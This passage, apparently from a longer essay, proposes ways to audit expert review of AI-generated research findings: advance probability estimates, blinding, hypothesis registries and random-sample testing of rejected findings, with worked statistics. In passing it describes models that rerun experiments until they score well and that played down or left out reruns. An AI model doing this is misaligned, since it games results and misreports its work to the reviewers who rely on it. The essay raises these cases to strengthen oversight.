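The easiest remedy is to ask experts for a probability before they see the result. Asking them afterwards doesn't work, because people who know a result tend to think they would have expected it. Betley's team avoided this by mixing the real result with invented ones, which also kept respondents from guessing that they were looking at something surprising.

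Kirgis's team asked 12 of its members for predictions before the agents ran their experiments. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the authors would give a paper at least a weak acceptance, and a 60% chance that the agents would find something the authors thought relevant. Neither rejection was therefore very surprising. A laboratory could collect such estimates for every AI finding it reviews, taking a minute or two for each. It would then know which of the rejected findings had surprised its experts.

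A laboratory could also hide whether a person or an AI produced a finding, so that distrust of machines doesn't affect the verdict, though this won't always work. Reviewers of blinded physics plans still identified most of the AI-written ones, and authors reviewing an answer to their own unpublished question could easily guess. Rewriting every submission in the same plain style might help.

Knowing the source of a result can also help a reviewer. If a model has a record of rerunning experiments until it gets a good score, the reviewer should know that. She needs to see how many runs and revisions came before the result, because approval means less after many attempts. A laboratory could give reviewers that history for both human and AI work without saying who or what produced it.

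### Registering every hypothesis

Bisht and colleagues propose requiring AI systems to record each hypothesis in a public database before any simulation or automated laboratory test of it begins, much as scientists already register clinical trials. Registration would be less of a burden for an AI than for a person, because the software that runs the experiment could submit the entry automatically.

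A register would show how many attempts it took to get a success. If an AI tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look true. A reader who sees only those 50 may be impressed, but wouldn't be if they could also see the other 950. A register that also recorded every training run would have exposed the reruns that Epoch's models played down or left out.

It would also preserve failures, which can be valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained partly on chemists' unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did.

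The database would reveal false rejections only if it also recorded which hypotheses experts turned down, why, and how likely they thought each one was. Bisht and colleagues don't propose that, and they admit getting everyone to take part would be hard. An AI could also explore the data first and register only the hypotheses that looked promising, unless the system that runs its experiments blocked unregistered tests.

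Registration can't recover ideas that no model proposes. When Bisht's team asked 12 models to suggest hypotheses based on published papers, answers from different companies' models were almost as similar to each other as repeated answers from one model. For papers on materials, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6.

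### Testing a random sample of rejected findings

None of these measures shows how many true findings experts reject. For that, someone has to test a random sample of the rejected ones, including those that seem hopeless. Suppose experts at a laboratory have rejected 2,000 AI findings. The laboratory picks 200 of them at random, tests them, and discovers that 6 are true. The estimated number of true findings among all the rejects is

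2,000 × 6/200 = 60

The laboratory has already recovered 6 of these, so about 54 remain among the 1,800 that it didn't test.

The estimate is rough because only six of the 200 sampled findings were true. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 1.1% to 6.4%, and multiplying by 2,000 gives a range of about 22 to 128 lost findings. Even if none of the 200 had been true, the laboratory couldn't have ruled out losing about 30.

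Whether 60 missed findings is a lot depends on how many true findings the experts accepted. If they accepted 300, they missed 60 out of 360, or about 17%. If they missed 22 instead, the figure would be 7%, and if they missed 128, it would be 30%.

To find out whether the experts were harder on surprises, the laboratory should sample surprising and expected rejects separately, using the probabilities it recorded beforehand. Suppose 1,500 of the rejects were surprising and 500 were expected, and that the laboratory tests 100 of each and finds 3 true ones in both samples:

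| | Surprising | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected findings | 1,500 | 500 |
| True in a sample of 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated true findings rejected | 45 | 15 |
| True findings accepted | 15 | 285 |
| Share of true findings rejected | 75% | 5% |
| 95% range for that share | 38% to 90% | 1% to 13% |

The total is still 60 lost findings, but the laboratory can now see that most of them were surprising. The two ranges don't overlap, so 200 tests would be enough to show a difference this large, but they wouldn't show that the experts were wrong to be stricter with surprising findings.

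In alignment research, the amount of work such an audit takes depends on the kind of output. Running a proof checker on 200 rejected proofs might take an afternoon if they are already in a form it can read. Rerunning 200 small training experiments would take more work, but AI agents could do much of it if someone checks their logs. Auditing an interpretation would involve testing it on new text and by changing the model, then judging whether the description was good enough.

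When experts reject a conceptual argument, usually no test can show whether they were right. A laboratory can measure how often experts accept wrong arguments by mixing in some with known flaws, as Ho's team did when it added methodological flaws to proposals. To measure how often they reject correct surprising arguments, it would need some that are known to be right and that the experts haven't seen before. Unpublished experimental results can be used this way, as emergent misalignment was in Betley's survey, but an argument about systems that nobody has built yet can't be checked against a result.
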